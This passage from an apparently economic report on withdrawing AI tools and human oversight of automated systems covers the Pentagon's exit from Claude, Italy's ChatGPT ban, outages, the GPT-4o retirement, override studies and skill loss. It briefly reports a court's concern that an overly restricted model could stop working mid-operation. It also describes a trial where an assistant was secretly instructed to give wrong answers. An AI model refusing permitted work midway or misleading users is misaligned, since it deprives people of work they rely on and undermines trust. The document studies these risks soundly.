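These accounts don't quite contradict each other. The BBC report ties that last week of use to the department as a whole, not specifically to Maven, and by Michael's own figures about a tenth of the work still had to move in September. However, Michael had an obvious interest in presenting the change as quick and easy. The BBC's sources included former officials and contractors, some of whom may have known the system at an earlier stage. Maven's usage records would settle the question.

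### Why the Pentagon missed its deadline

Lauren Kahn, a former defence official now at Georgetown University, told the BBC that the time taken showed that such systems "are not just plug and play". The difficulty of removing Claude from Palantir's software is a good explanation of the delay if analysts were still using it through Maven in late September, which is disputed. If Maven had moved off Claude months earlier, something else must have held up the last tenth.

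The war could have had a similar effect. Changing the software that analysts rely on is riskier during a military campaign, so the combat uses would probably move last. That fits the BBC's account but fits badly with Michael's claim that Maven moved early.

Certification probably slowed the switch during the spring and summer, when the department was still testing replacements. User preference probably mattered most at the start. In March one contractor called Claude "the best" and complained that xAI's Grok gave inconsistent answers. By September, Michael claimed that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster. Both may have been right, since the rival models had six months to improve. Staff also had a strong reason to comply regardless of which model they preferred, since one official said "no one wants to end their career over this".

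The lawsuits gave people another reason to wait. The government had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic challenged both designations. MeriTalk reports that a federal judge in California sided with the company on 27 August, six months after Hegseth's order. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, and ten days later the department announced that it had finished. But two weeks before the appeal ruling, Michael had already promised completion by the end of September, so the ruling is very unlikely to have started the final push.

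Integration and the war are therefore the most likely causes of the final delay if the BBC's sources are right, but if Michael is right about Maven, the public evidence doesn't make any one explanation more likely than the others.

### One AI supplier for several others

After leaving Claude, the Pentagon signed contracts with OpenAI, Google and xAI rather than returning the work to people. Its use of Excel seems to have been a stopgap for some tasks. Michael told reporters that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute, and that the Pentagon now aimed to have several. One official told Vincent that members of their team had to run every piece of work through AI at least once before bringing it in. The case shows how long a powerful organisation with an unusually strong motive took to change supplier, but it gives almost no evidence about how long analysts would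 need to learn to sort drone footage without AI, or how many more analysts the Pentagon would have to hire.

It also gives no reliable figure for lost work. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes' work with Claude at home would take four hours on government systems. But this official blamed the lack of features such as agents and access to email on the government's unclassified AI platform, so the comparison doesn't measure how much replacing Claude slowed work.

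Anthropic also lost business, and says that the Pentagon's designation of it as a supply chain risk cost it billions of dollars, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The judges who upheld the designation treated dependence on Anthropic as a serious military risk, partly because an overly restricted model might shut down in the middle of an operation. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that they also gave weight to the fact that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory send out updates. Using several suppliers gives the Pentagon an alternative if one model fails, though each of those suppliers also trains its own model.

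The exit may also be less complete than the October statement suggests. On 20 November a CNBC interviewer asked Michael whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all. He replied, "Not for sort of war activities", and also excluded supply chain work and uses that Anthropic prohibits, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). His answer leaves open other uses. The legal dispute was also continuing, and on 18 November the government asked the full appeals court not to rehear the case, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026).

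### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

On 1 April 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns. OpenAI answered the authority's objections, and Italians regained access on 28 April. Unlike the Pentagon case, the ban gave economists a comparison group, because developers in neighbouring countries could still use ChatGPT. GitHub, the largest website for sharing program code, records its users' daily activity. If, for example, activity fell by 5% in Italy and 2% elsewhere, researchers could attribute the extra three percentage points to the ban, provided that activity would otherwise have changed equally in both places.

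Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared about 8,000 developers in Italy, Austria and France. They reported that Italian developers' output fell by around half in the first two business days after Italy's ChatGPT ban and then recovered. That figure uses a narrow measure of output, the chance that a developer would publish a new version of a program on a given day, which fell by 1.2 percentage points compared with an average of 2.4%. The fall appeared only among developers who listed an employer or other organisation, and broader measures of their output showed no clear change.

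Italians soon looked for ways around the ban. Google searches for virtual private networks, which can hide a user's location, jumped on the first working day. The number of people using Tor bridges, a form of anonymous connection that is hard to block, was about 9% higher over the week. Kreitmeir and Raschky suspected that developers did worse on the two bad days because they spent time searching for these workarounds, not because they lacked ChatGPT.

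*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) replaced this analysis with a much larger one. It examined over 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison and covered four working days before the ban and four after. Overall output did not change significantly. The clearest loss was in closing issues (resolving reported bugs and requests). The chance that a user would close an issue on a given day fell by nearly a third of its average.

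Less experienced developers did better without ChatGPT. For two business days they were about 10% more likely to produce something, and project owners accepted a larger share of their proposed changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky think beginners may have been losing time to ChatGPT's mistakes, though they can't rule out that ChatGPT was simply a distraction. They measured experience by the age of a developer's GitHub account, so a veteran programmer who joined the site in 2018 counted as inexperienced.

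Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, studied the entire ban, the eight weeks before it and the four weeks after. They compared developers in Italy with those in France and Portugal, 88,022 in total. During the ban, Italian developers' combined output of new projects, code changes and proposals to merge them fell by 6.4%, and their use of new programming languages fell by 8.4%. After ChatGPT returned, they did 9.6% more reviewing and discussion of each other's work. In this study, beginners' output had benefited most from ChatGPT, the opposite of what Kreitmeir and Raschky found.

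The studies' different lengths may explain part of the disagreement. A beginner could gain from a few days without bad advice and still lose from a month without any help. Kreitmeir and Raschky's estimates fit this explanation, since the beginners' gain shrank after the second day. The four-week study is the better guide to a lasting withdrawal, but its 6.4% loss is an average that includes people who had never used ChatGPT. If only a quarter of the Italian developers had been using it, those users would have produced about 26% less. Italians could also still use GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that runs on OpenAI's technology. AI models have improved since 2023 and now do far more of the work in programming, so a similar ban today would probably reduce output more.

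### What stops during an outage

AI services fail often enough for researchers to compare hundreds of interruptions. In *AIDA*, Wu (2026) compiled a register of 5,868 incidents since January 2025 at 30 providers of AI and related computing services, and used it to study automated trading on Ethereum, a public blockchain. Ethereum's shared ledger shows when someone installs a new trading program and when existing programs trade, so Wu could distinguish people who need AI to build software from software that needs AI to run.

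Wu estimated the effect of an eight-hour disruption at OpenAI or Anthropic on the number of operators releasing a new trading program:

| Day | Operators releasing a program, compared with usual |
|---|---|
| Day of the outage | 67% |
| One day later | 82% |
| Two days later | 66% |
| Three days later | 123% |

Wu's explanation is that the outage delays both programs awaiting their final tests and programs that developers are still writing. If ten operators normally release a program each day, about 34 would do so in the four days after an outage, rather than 40. The true shortfall could be anywhere from close to zero to 12. Some of the missing programs may also appear after the fourth day, which would mean the outage only delayed them.

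Programs that were already running kept working. They have to act within milliseconds, too fast to consult an AI model over the internet. Trades that exploit price differences between exchanges ran at 99% of their usual rate during outages. Liquidations, in which a program repays part of a borrower's debt in return for discounted collateral, were at half their usual level or lower. But the drop did not clearly start and end with the outages, and Wu does not explain it.

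Wu can't see which operators use AI. The best evidence that they do is that the same operators kept creating contracts of all kinds, most of them unrelated to trading, at 94% of the usual rate on the day of an outage. If that reading is correct, dependence on AI can be hard to notice. A company whose developers can no longer maintain its payment software without AI would still pay invoices during an outage. It would discover the problem only when a tax rule changed and somebody had to rewrite the code.

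In other jobs, an outage can have an immediate effect, or it may have none. Cheng, Lin and Zhao's "Does Generative AI Facilitate Investor Trading?" (2025) found that share trading fell during ChatGPT outages, especially in companies with fresh news. By contrast, Wu cites research by Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2025) in which customer-support agents who had used an AI assistant for several months kept their faster pace when it went down, apparently because they had learned from it. That assistant suggested replies, which the agents could edit or ignore, so they were still practising the job. People who hand over a whole task may learn much less, and an outage of a few hours can't show how long the agents would have kept their speed.

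### When users won't let a model go

In summer 2026, users of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 lost access to it for about 18 days. Waiting is much less attractive over 18 days than over eight hours, but switching may not be worthwhile either. A company that needed more than a month to replace a model, as many in the VentureBeat survey did, would still have been rebuilding its application when Fable 5 returned, even if it had started on the first day. A tested substitute would have been far more useful, but the company would have had to prepare it beforehand.

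Withdrawing a model can also cause problems for its supplier. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning. Many users protested, and some described it as losing a friend. Within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers.

These users had very little to move, because the replacement was already in the same app and required no new contract or rebuilt software. They mostly faced the psychological cost that Farrell and Klemperer include among switching costs, along with the loss of some habits and carefully written instructions that worked best with GPT-4o. Such attachment usually helps a supplier keep its customers, but here it meant that OpenAI had to keep running a model it wanted to drop, because the customers who complained could also cancel their subscriptions.

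The protests delayed GPT-4o's retirement by about six months. In late January 2026 OpenAI announced that the model would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, and it went ahead despite renewed protests. OpenAI said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. That figure understates the attachment, because people without a subscription could no longer choose GPT-4o, and 0.1% of ChatGPT's users could still be hundreds of thousands of people. A supplier that needed to withdraw a popular model for safety reasons could face the same resistance, whereas pausing the training of an unreleased model would not provoke it.

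### Comparing the withdrawals

| Case | Who or what forced the exit | Notice | Substitute | Time taken | Measured loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude at the Pentagon, 2026 | Defence secretary | Six months | Models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, with some manual work | Just over seven months to leave | No reliable figure |
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | Data protection authority | One day | Workarounds and other AI tools | Four weeks until access returned | No clear overall fall over four working days (Kreitmeir and Raschky); 6.4% less output over four weeks (Bonabi and colleagues) |
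| AI outages and trading software, 2025–2026 | Service failures | None | Unknown | Eight hours in Wu's estimate | A third fewer operators releasing programs that day; about 15% fewer over four days |
| GPT-4o, August 2025 | OpenAI | None | GPT-5 | Days until access returned for subscribers | No reliable figure |
| GPT-4o, February 2026 | OpenAI | About two weeks | Newer OpenAI models | Permanent | No reliable figure |

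The careful measurements come from withdrawals that lasted between a few hours and four weeks, and it would be wrong to scale them up. Wu's four-day shortfall equals about 60% of one normal day's releases. Multiplying that by 90 to estimate the effect of a month without the service would give a loss of 54 days' releases in a 30-day month, which is impossible. In a month-long outage, developers would switch suppliers or write more of the code themselves, and the loss would depend on how well they could do either.

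A large firm could find out more by taking AI away from a few randomly chosen teams for three months and comparing their work with that of the other teams. It would have to ban every AI tool, not only the usual one, or it would mostly measure how quickly people switch to another. Three months would give the teams time to relearn old methods, so the firm could see how much of their lost output they recovered.

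## Experiments and field records on override and on the skill it needs

While an automated system is in use, its deployer relies on people to notice when it goes wrong. Researchers have studied how well people do this with hiring tests, bail decisions, medical images and computer code. They examined three questions that are easy to confuse: whether people override the system, whether their overrides are right, and whether they could do the work without the system.

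The same person can do well on one of these and badly on another. Suppose a system handles 1,000 payments and gets 50 of them wrong. A clerk overrides 60 of its decisions, correcting 20 errors but spoiling 40 payments that were fine. She is not approving everything unread, and she has caught two fifths of the system's mistakes, but her overrides have raised the number of wrong payments from 50 to 70. These figures also don't measure her ability to process the 1,000 payments herself.

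### Overruling older algorithms

To judge an override, a researcher needs to know what would have happened without it, but usually can't observe it. For example, when a manager rejects an applicant whom a test recommends, nobody finds out how long that applicant would have stayed in the job.

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, got round this by comparing managers with one another. They studied 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service work but still let managers hire against its advice. According to an earlier version of the paper, which covered 131 of the firms' locations, the test lengthened the time that new workers stayed by about 15%. Managers who overruled the test more often hired workers who left sooner than those hired by managers who had similar applicants and followed it more closely. The opposite would be expected if managers overruled the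 test because they had spotted something it missed. But length of stay isn't the only measure of a good worker, and a manager might reasonably prefer someone excellent who leaves after four months to someone mediocre who stays for six.

Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, measured profit directly in an experiment at a retailer of car spare parts, where managers could override a tool that made decisions from the retailer's data. Overall, the overrides significantly reduced profits, but managers did better than the tool on products whose sales were still growing and worse on mature and declining ones. Newer products have a shorter sales history for the tool to learn from, which probably makes managers' knowledge of the trade more valuable. The retailer could therefore do better by allowing overrides only for newer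 products than by allowing all or none.

Bail decisions are harder to study because when a judge detains a defendant before trial, nobody learns what the defendant would have done if released. An algorithm recommends release or detention based on the risk that the defendant will miss court or commit another offence, and the judge makes the decision.

In a hypothetical group of 100 defendants with the same risk score, 20 would misbehave if released. A judge detains ten. If she picks them at random, about 18 of the 90 she releases will misbehave, or 20%. If she is skilled at spotting risk and eight of the ten would have misbehaved, only 12 of the 90 will, or 13%. A researcher can see the 13%, but it proves the judge's skill only if the researcher also knows that 20% of all 100 would have misbehaved.

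Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, estimated how all defendants with a given score would have behaved if released. In the American city they studied, cases reached judges more or less at random, so all the judges saw similar defendants. Some judges released nearly everyone with a given score, and the behaviour of those defendants gave a rough estimate for the whole group.

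By this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of them chose no better than at random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. Angelova and colleagues found signs that these judges made more use of relevant information the algorithm lacked and overreacted less to striking events. Abolishing overrides would improve most judges' decisions but worsen those of the best judges. A court would also struggle to identify the best judges, since a judge with only a few dozen overrides could look good by luck.

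An accident created a different kind of test for child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who take calls about possible neglect or abuse and decide which to investigate. In August 2016 the county began showing them a risk score from 1 to 20, which an algorithm calculated from public records about the family. Because of a technical fault, the algorithm received some wrong data, so the workers sometimes saw the wrong score. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, calculated the correct scores and compared them with the workers' decisions in 11,802 cases from before and after the county introduced the score.

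The workers clearly took notice of the score. They had investigated 58% of the cases that the algorithm would have placed in its highest risk group, and this rose to 71% once they could see scores. But they did not follow it blindly, as the cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15 show:

| Displayed score | Share of cases investigated | Share of investigated cases in which the family then received services |
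|---|---|---|
| Too low | Almost 60% | More than 50% |
| Correct or too high | About 30% | 15% |

De-Arteaga and colleagues used the last column to check whether the call workers were right. After an investigation begins, a social worker visits the family and decides whether to offer services. The check is incomplete because nobody visited the families whose cases the call workers closed, but it suggests that the call workers had noticed real problems that the displayed score understated.

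Workers were worse at correcting scores that were too high. The software labelled the riskiest cases as mandatory investigations, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close one. Workers investigated 66% of cases with this label and 57% of those that had it by mistake. The difference is fairly small, and an unnecessary investigation can be very distressing for a family.

The call workers in Allegheny County probably did better than the judges because they were correcting an algorithm that had malfunctioned, whereas most of the judges' overrides second-guessed one that was working as intended. The workers could look up the correct records and had heard the call themselves. They had also learned to make these decisions before the score existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether workers who started later and had always had the score would notice as much.

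More override is therefore not always better. As the models of authority imply, it helps mainly where reviewers have information that the system lacks.

### Making an override expensive

Recommendations can also change what people decide without telling them anything new. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received an algorithm's recommendation in some cases but not in others. A lenient recommendation made judges 30–40% more likely to be lenient in borderline cases. Albright thinks the recommendations changed the consequences of certain decisions for judges, perhaps by giving a judge who followed one an excuse if the decision went wrong.

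Public pressure can also make people override less often. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then returned to normal shortly afterwards. Misconduct by defendants hardly changed, so the judges were not making noticeably better use of the algorithm.

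A supplier can also design software so that overriding takes more effort than agreeing. In an antitrust complaint filed in August 2024, the US Justice Department alleged that RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, made it very easy for property managers to accept a recommended rent but required a business justification for rejecting one. According to the complaint, RealPage's pricing advisers could dispute the justification and take the matter to the manager's superior. The company also encouraged landlords to use automatic acceptance, which put recommendations into effect within preset limits without anyone approving each one.

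RealPage replied that landlords were always free to reject its recommendations and often did. That doesn't contradict the claim that rejecting them was a nuisance. The payment clerk from the earlier example shows how much a nuisance can matter. She would bear 50 euros of the loss from a fraud and a phone call costs her 4 euros' worth of time, so she calls only if the chance of fraud is above 8%. Now suppose that whenever she blocks a payment she must also write a justification, which costs her k euros' worth of time and trouble. If p is the chance of fraud, she then calls only if

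(50 − k)p > 4.

If k is 25, the threshold doubles to 16%. If k is 50, she never calls, even if she is certain of fraud, because the paperwork would cancel out the benefit of finding it. A rule about overriding can therefore stop people from checking, and the company's records would show only that its staff agreed with the system.

Requiring staff to justify overrides can still be a good idea. The firms that Hoffman and colleagues studied might well have gained by asking managers to explain why they hired against the test's recommendation. To avoid discouraging staff from checking the system, a firm could also ask them to explain a random sample of the cases where they agreed with it.

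The Justice Department's main complaint against RealPage was that its software used confidential data from competing landlords, which helped them keep rents up together. An override that lowered the rent might have been a mistake for the landlord but a relief to the tenant, who had no say in how hard it was to override the software. In November 2025 the department announced a proposed settlement under which RealPage would stop using competing landlords' confidential current data to set rents, train its models on such data only if they were at least a year old, and redesign features that had limited price cuts or aligned competitors' prices. It would also accept a court-appointed monitor. RealPage admitted no wrongdoing.

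### Checking what a language model writes

All of these studies concern older algorithms, which turn a fixed set of data into a score or a recommendation. A language model can produce a page of fluent reasoning with a mistake anywhere in it, so a reviewer has more to check and reads more argument that could persuade them. Recent trials have planted errors in such output to see how many people notice them.

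In "Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial" (2026), Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave gave 1,372 people puzzles whose most tempting answer is wrong. Some could consult an AI assistant, which had hidden instructions to answer some puzzles correctly and others incorrectly. Compared with working without an assistant, accuracy in the first of three experiments was 25 percentage points higher when the AI was right and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Access to the assistant also made people more confident, even when the assistant had misled them.

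These figures imply that people can gain on average from an assistant whose mistakes they often fail to catch. If the assistant is right with probability r and the two effects stay the same, access to it changes accuracy by

25r − 15(1 − r)

percentage points. This is positive whenever r is above 37.5%. With an assistant that is right 90% of the time, people gain 21 points on average, though they still do 15 points worse than they would have alone on the puzzles it gets wrong.

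Shaw and Nave's other experiments put people under time pressure, or paid them for each right answer and gave them feedback. Payment and feedback improved people's scores, but a faulty assistant still lowered them. This is less encouraging than the simple model of the payment clerk, in which doubling her small share of the loss was enough to make her check. A financial stake may not help much if someone reads a plausible answer and sees no reason to doubt it.

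Professional training doesn't remove the problem either. "Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians" (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had already taken a course on using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor worked through six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. Half the doctors received only sound advice, while the others received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. The average score for diagnostic reasoning was 84.9% in the first group and 73.3% in the second. If the whole difference came from the three cases with bad advice, the second group's scores on them were about 23 percentage points lower.

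The work required to correct an error also affects whether people override a system. In "Bias in the Loop" (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues asked 2,784 people to review an AI system's suggestions in an annotation task. Participants who had to supply a correction whenever they flagged an error became less engaged and accepted more wrong suggestions. People who were sceptical about AI caught errors more reliably than those who were enthusiastic about it. A deployer could consider this when choosing reviewers, although sceptics might also reject more correct suggestions.

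None of these trials closely resembles a job that someone has done for years. Their participants had little to lose, and the doctors in the second group received bad advice in half their cases, much more often than most firms would tolerate. Errors that common could easily make people suspicious. A reviewer who has approved 500 correct answers in a row is probably less alert, so the trials may well overstate how many errors people would catch at work. But a professional who knows the client, or can ring the patient's previous doctor, has information that the participants lacked.

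### Finding polyps without AI

People who could catch a system's errors when it was introduced may later lose that ability, as the models of skill loss predict. The best-known measurement of this comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. AI software can mark possible polyps on the screen during the examination. A standard measure of doctors' performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

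Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021 and used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648. This is a surprising drop over such a short period because all 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

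Other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to see more people from their waiting lists. Their total number of examinations, counting those with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors were busier and may have been seeing different patients. The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they could not adjust for everything and had no data on how long doctors spent looking. The centres with the highest detection rates beforehand showed the largest falls, which could partly be a return to normal after an unusually good few months.

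The examinations with AI are another reason for caution. In a separate trial, the same software had raised detection by about a fifth. A similar gain would have taken the Polish doctors from 28.4%, their rate without AI a few months earlier, to about 34%, but they found adenomas in only 25.3% of their examinations with AI. They might have come to depend on the software and become careless even when it was on. But a change in patients or workload would also have lowered detection both with and without AI, and that seems at least as likely.

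The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed, from 0.062 per examination before to 0.063 after. These figures are based on only about 49 and 41 growths, so they can't rule out a moderate loss.

Even if AI caused the whole fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who are used to AI support become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it. A doctor can correct these failures of effort much faster than a loss of knowledge. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence of lost skills.

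A newer trial in Norway looked at what happens after the software is gone. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases. They recorded how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
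|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors found significantly more polyps with AI. They seemed to keep part of the gain after the AI was removed, but their patients in the last phase were older and fewer had inflammatory bowel disease. After adjusting for such differences, Pedersen and colleagues found no clear change from the first phase to the last in either group.

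They suggest that the Polish doctors' lapse may have been temporary, because Budzyń and colleagues measured it while the doctors were still using AI on other days. Another possible explanation is that the experienced Norwegians paid too little attention to the software to become dependent on it. It did not help them, and some doctors found its sounds and false alarms irritating.

The Norwegian result is also less reassuring than it looks. The margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in Poland. The trial counted only polyps of at least 5 millimetres, so it would also have missed any decline in finding smaller ones.

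Other results are mildly encouraging. Pedersen and colleagues cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which doctors' detection rates without AI did not decline after AI was introduced. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (2025), Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues compared six doctors and found that those who had trained with AI went on to score better on quality measures than those who had trained without it. Six doctors are far too few to settle the matter, and doctors also improve with time. Overall, the colonoscopy studies give some reason to worry about attention but little evidence so far of a lasting loss of skill. The fast rate of forgetting that Park and colleagues took from colonoscopy data for their model is therefore very uncertain.

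### Learning to program with an assistant

A person can also fail to acquire a skill in the first place. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested this with 52 programmers, most of whom had at least seven years' experience. Each had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks using Trio, a Python programming library that was new to them. Half were allowed to use an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, that tested whether they understood the library's concepts, could read code that used it and could find errors in such code. Someone needs these skills to supervise an AI that writes code with the library.

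Participants with the AI assistant scored 17 percentage points lower than those without it, and they did not finish significantly faster. Some spent more than 30% of their time writing questions to the assistant. Shen and Tamkin think the group without it learned more because they ran into errors and had to solve them.

They also watched recordings of every session and sorted the people with an assistant by how they used it:

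| Use of the assistant | Average time in minutes | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 22 | 65% |
| Left all the programming to it | 19.5 | 39% |
| Began with questions and gradually handed over the work | 22 | 35% |
| Relied on it repeatedly to find and fix errors | 31 | 24% |

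The people who handed everything to the assistant finished only two and a half minutes sooner than those who asked about concepts, and they scored 26 points lower on the quiz. But these groups averaged only about four people, and participants chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations may have been keener to learn. A trial that randomly assigned people a method would show whether the method itself helps.

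Tamkin works for Anthropic, which sells AI programming tools and so had no commercial reason to want this result. Participants took the quiz straight after the tasks, so it doesn't show what they would remember a month later or whether the AI group would catch up with more practice. The assistant was a chatbot based on GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Newer tools can write, run and correct a whole program themselves, which leaves the user fewer errors to learn from.

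The experiment supports the worry about the missing junior loop, the loss of the routine work from which newcomers used to learn. It also suggests that a firm could partly remedy this by keeping the assistant but requiring new staff to explain the code it writes before using it. Judging by the table, this would take them a few extra minutes per task.

### Accountants who had to start again

When an automated system disappears, most deployers buy another, as the Pentagon did. A Finnish accounting and IT services company instead returned part of the work to people. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) reports on interviews with the company's accountants about what followed.

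The work concerned fixed assets, such as machinery, whose value a company writes down over several years. In Finland the amounts in a company's accounts can differ from those in its tax return, and accountants must track the difference, sometimes for many years. For about a decade the firm had used specialised software that did this almost automatically. The software was reliable, and its maker kept it up to date with the law. The accountants trusted it so much that they paid little attention in training sessions about new tax rules, because they knew the software would handle the changes.

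In 2015 the firm's management replaced the old software with a general accounting system that left the accountants to do much of this work by hand. They had a chance to say which features they needed, but could not give a full list because they no longer knew everything the old software did. The new system lacked a function for allocating certain depreciation differences, which somebody had dismissed as a luxury. Months later the accountants noticed that figures in the balance sheet did not match, and discovered that nobody had made the allocations for two years. According to iTnews' *AI and skillsets*, the firm's clients had major problems as a result.

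One accountant had forgotten how to do the work by hand, and another, who joined the task after the software arrived, had never learned. The software made them equally dependent, but a test of how much people forget would have identified only the first.

They recovered by several routes:

- They studied the tax rules and attended courses run by the chamber of commerce.
- They copied the old software's tax form into Excel and worked out its logic, checking new calculations against old records that they could still open.
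- They solved difficult cases together and wrote manuals for themselves and for new colleagues.
- For the hardest cases, they paid the old software's maker for advice.

This took a lot of effort, and one accountant went from spending a little of her time on fixed assets to spending most of it on them, but it didn't take decades. The accountants could relearn the work because the rules, the old records and outside experts were all still available. That supports the models in which people can learn from scratch at a normal pace, as long as somebody preserves the means of teaching. Less reassuringly, the most reliable source of expertise was the supplier the firm had just left. If every firm had used the same software and its maker had closed, recovery would have been much harder.

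Rinta-Kahila and colleagues relied on interviewees' recollections instead of testing their skills, and only three interviewees had used both systems. Some of the disruption would have occurred even if nobody had forgotten anything, because the new system required more manual work. The firm's accounting manager thought it was valuable to understand the figures again, but he complained about the time it took and still expected more automation.

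Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023) conclude in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* that workers and managers may both fail to notice that skills have eroded while the software works. In this case, the accountants' dependence on the software had caused no errors for years, so ordinary performance figures would not have revealed it. A trial month without the software would have exposed the lost skills while the firm could still switch the software back on.

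### Rare and serious errors

Judging by the hiring and bail studies, a company may be right to have its staff defer to a good system on ordinary errors, which are common enough for researchers to count. But deferring can be a serious mistake if a few errors do far more harm than the rest.

Suppose a system processes 10,000 payments a year. It makes 200 mistakes that cost 100 euros each and approves one forged invoice for 200,000 euros. If the clerks never override it, the company loses 220,000 euros a year.

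Now suppose the clerks override 300 of the ordinary payments. They correct 60 small mistakes and introduce 240 new ones, so the number of small mistakes rises to 380. If the clerks also catch the forgery with probability c, the expected yearly loss is

38,000 + 200,000 × (1 − c) euros.

This is less than 220,000 euros whenever c is above 9%. But the share of correct payments has fallen from 98% to about 96%, so anyone judging by the number of errors would advise the company to stop its clerks from interfering.

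The company can't learn c from its own records in any reasonable time, because it gets only one forgery a year. If the clerks caught one of the five forgeries in five years, c could plausibly be 2% or 60%. The company also can't infer c from how often the clerks override the system, or from how much better the system does than the clerks on average. Staff who have rightly learned to trust the system on ordinary payments may have stopped looking closely at any payments.

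Planting false invoices would give an answer much sooner. If c were 9%, the clerks would have only about a 2% chance of missing 40 planted forgeries in a row, so a company whose clerks missed all 40 could be fairly sure they weren't worth keeping as a safeguard against forgery, at least in their present role. Airports already do something similar, using software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage and tells the security officer afterwards that the image was false. This measures how many of the inserted weapons officers find, and gives them practice at recognising something most of them will almost never see in a real bag.

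## Labour-market evidence on workers' power to refuse, override or quit

A worker who spots a system's mistake may still go along with it if she fears losing her job and her alternatives are poor.

Suppose scheduling software tells a warehouse worker to move a load that she thinks is too heavy, and she would pay up to 200 euros to avoid it. If she refuses, there is a 10% chance that her employer will dismiss her. She earns 2,000 euros a month. If dismissed, she expects to spend three months on benefits of 1,000 euros a month and then find a job paying 1,900. Over two years she would lose 5,100 euros, so refusing has an expected cost of 510 euros, and she moves the load. A colleague in the same position, but with a standing offer of 1,950 euros a month from another depot, would lose only 1,200 euros if dismissed, so he refuses because his expected cost is 120 euros.

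If q is the chance that a refusal leads to dismissal and L is what the worker would then lose, the worker's expected loss from refusing is q × L. A better outside option reduces L, while unions and employment law mostly reduce q.

### How employers gain from weak outside options

Economists measure how readily workers leave by the elasticity of labour supply to a single employer, e. If e is 4, an employer that cuts pay by 1% ends up with about 4% fewer workers. Suppose each worker adds p to the employer's revenue, everyone gets the same wage w, and the number of workers is proportional to wᵉ. The employer's profit is then proportional to

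(p − w) × wᵉ,

which is highest when

w = e/(1 + e) × p.

For a worker who adds 25 euros an hour, the formula gives these wages:

| Elasticity, e | Share of what the worker adds | Hourly wage in euros |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80% | 20.00 |
| 1 | 50% | 12.50 |
| 0.1 | 9% | 2.27 |

"Estimating Labor Market Power" (2022), by José Azar, Steven Berry and Ioana Marinescu, uses applications on a large American job board to estimate that workers produce about 21% more than they earn. This corresponds to an elasticity of nearly 5, so ordinary American employers seem to have some power over wages, but much less than the lower rows of the table imply.

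In the model, an employer with power over wages may still limit monitoring, because cutting pay can be more profitable. Suppose monitoring would bring a warehouse 1 euro per worker per hour, and workers dislike it as much as an hourly pay cut of 2 euros. An employer that can cut pay freely would rather cut it by 2 euros than introduce monitoring, since it gains more and the same number of workers would leave either way.

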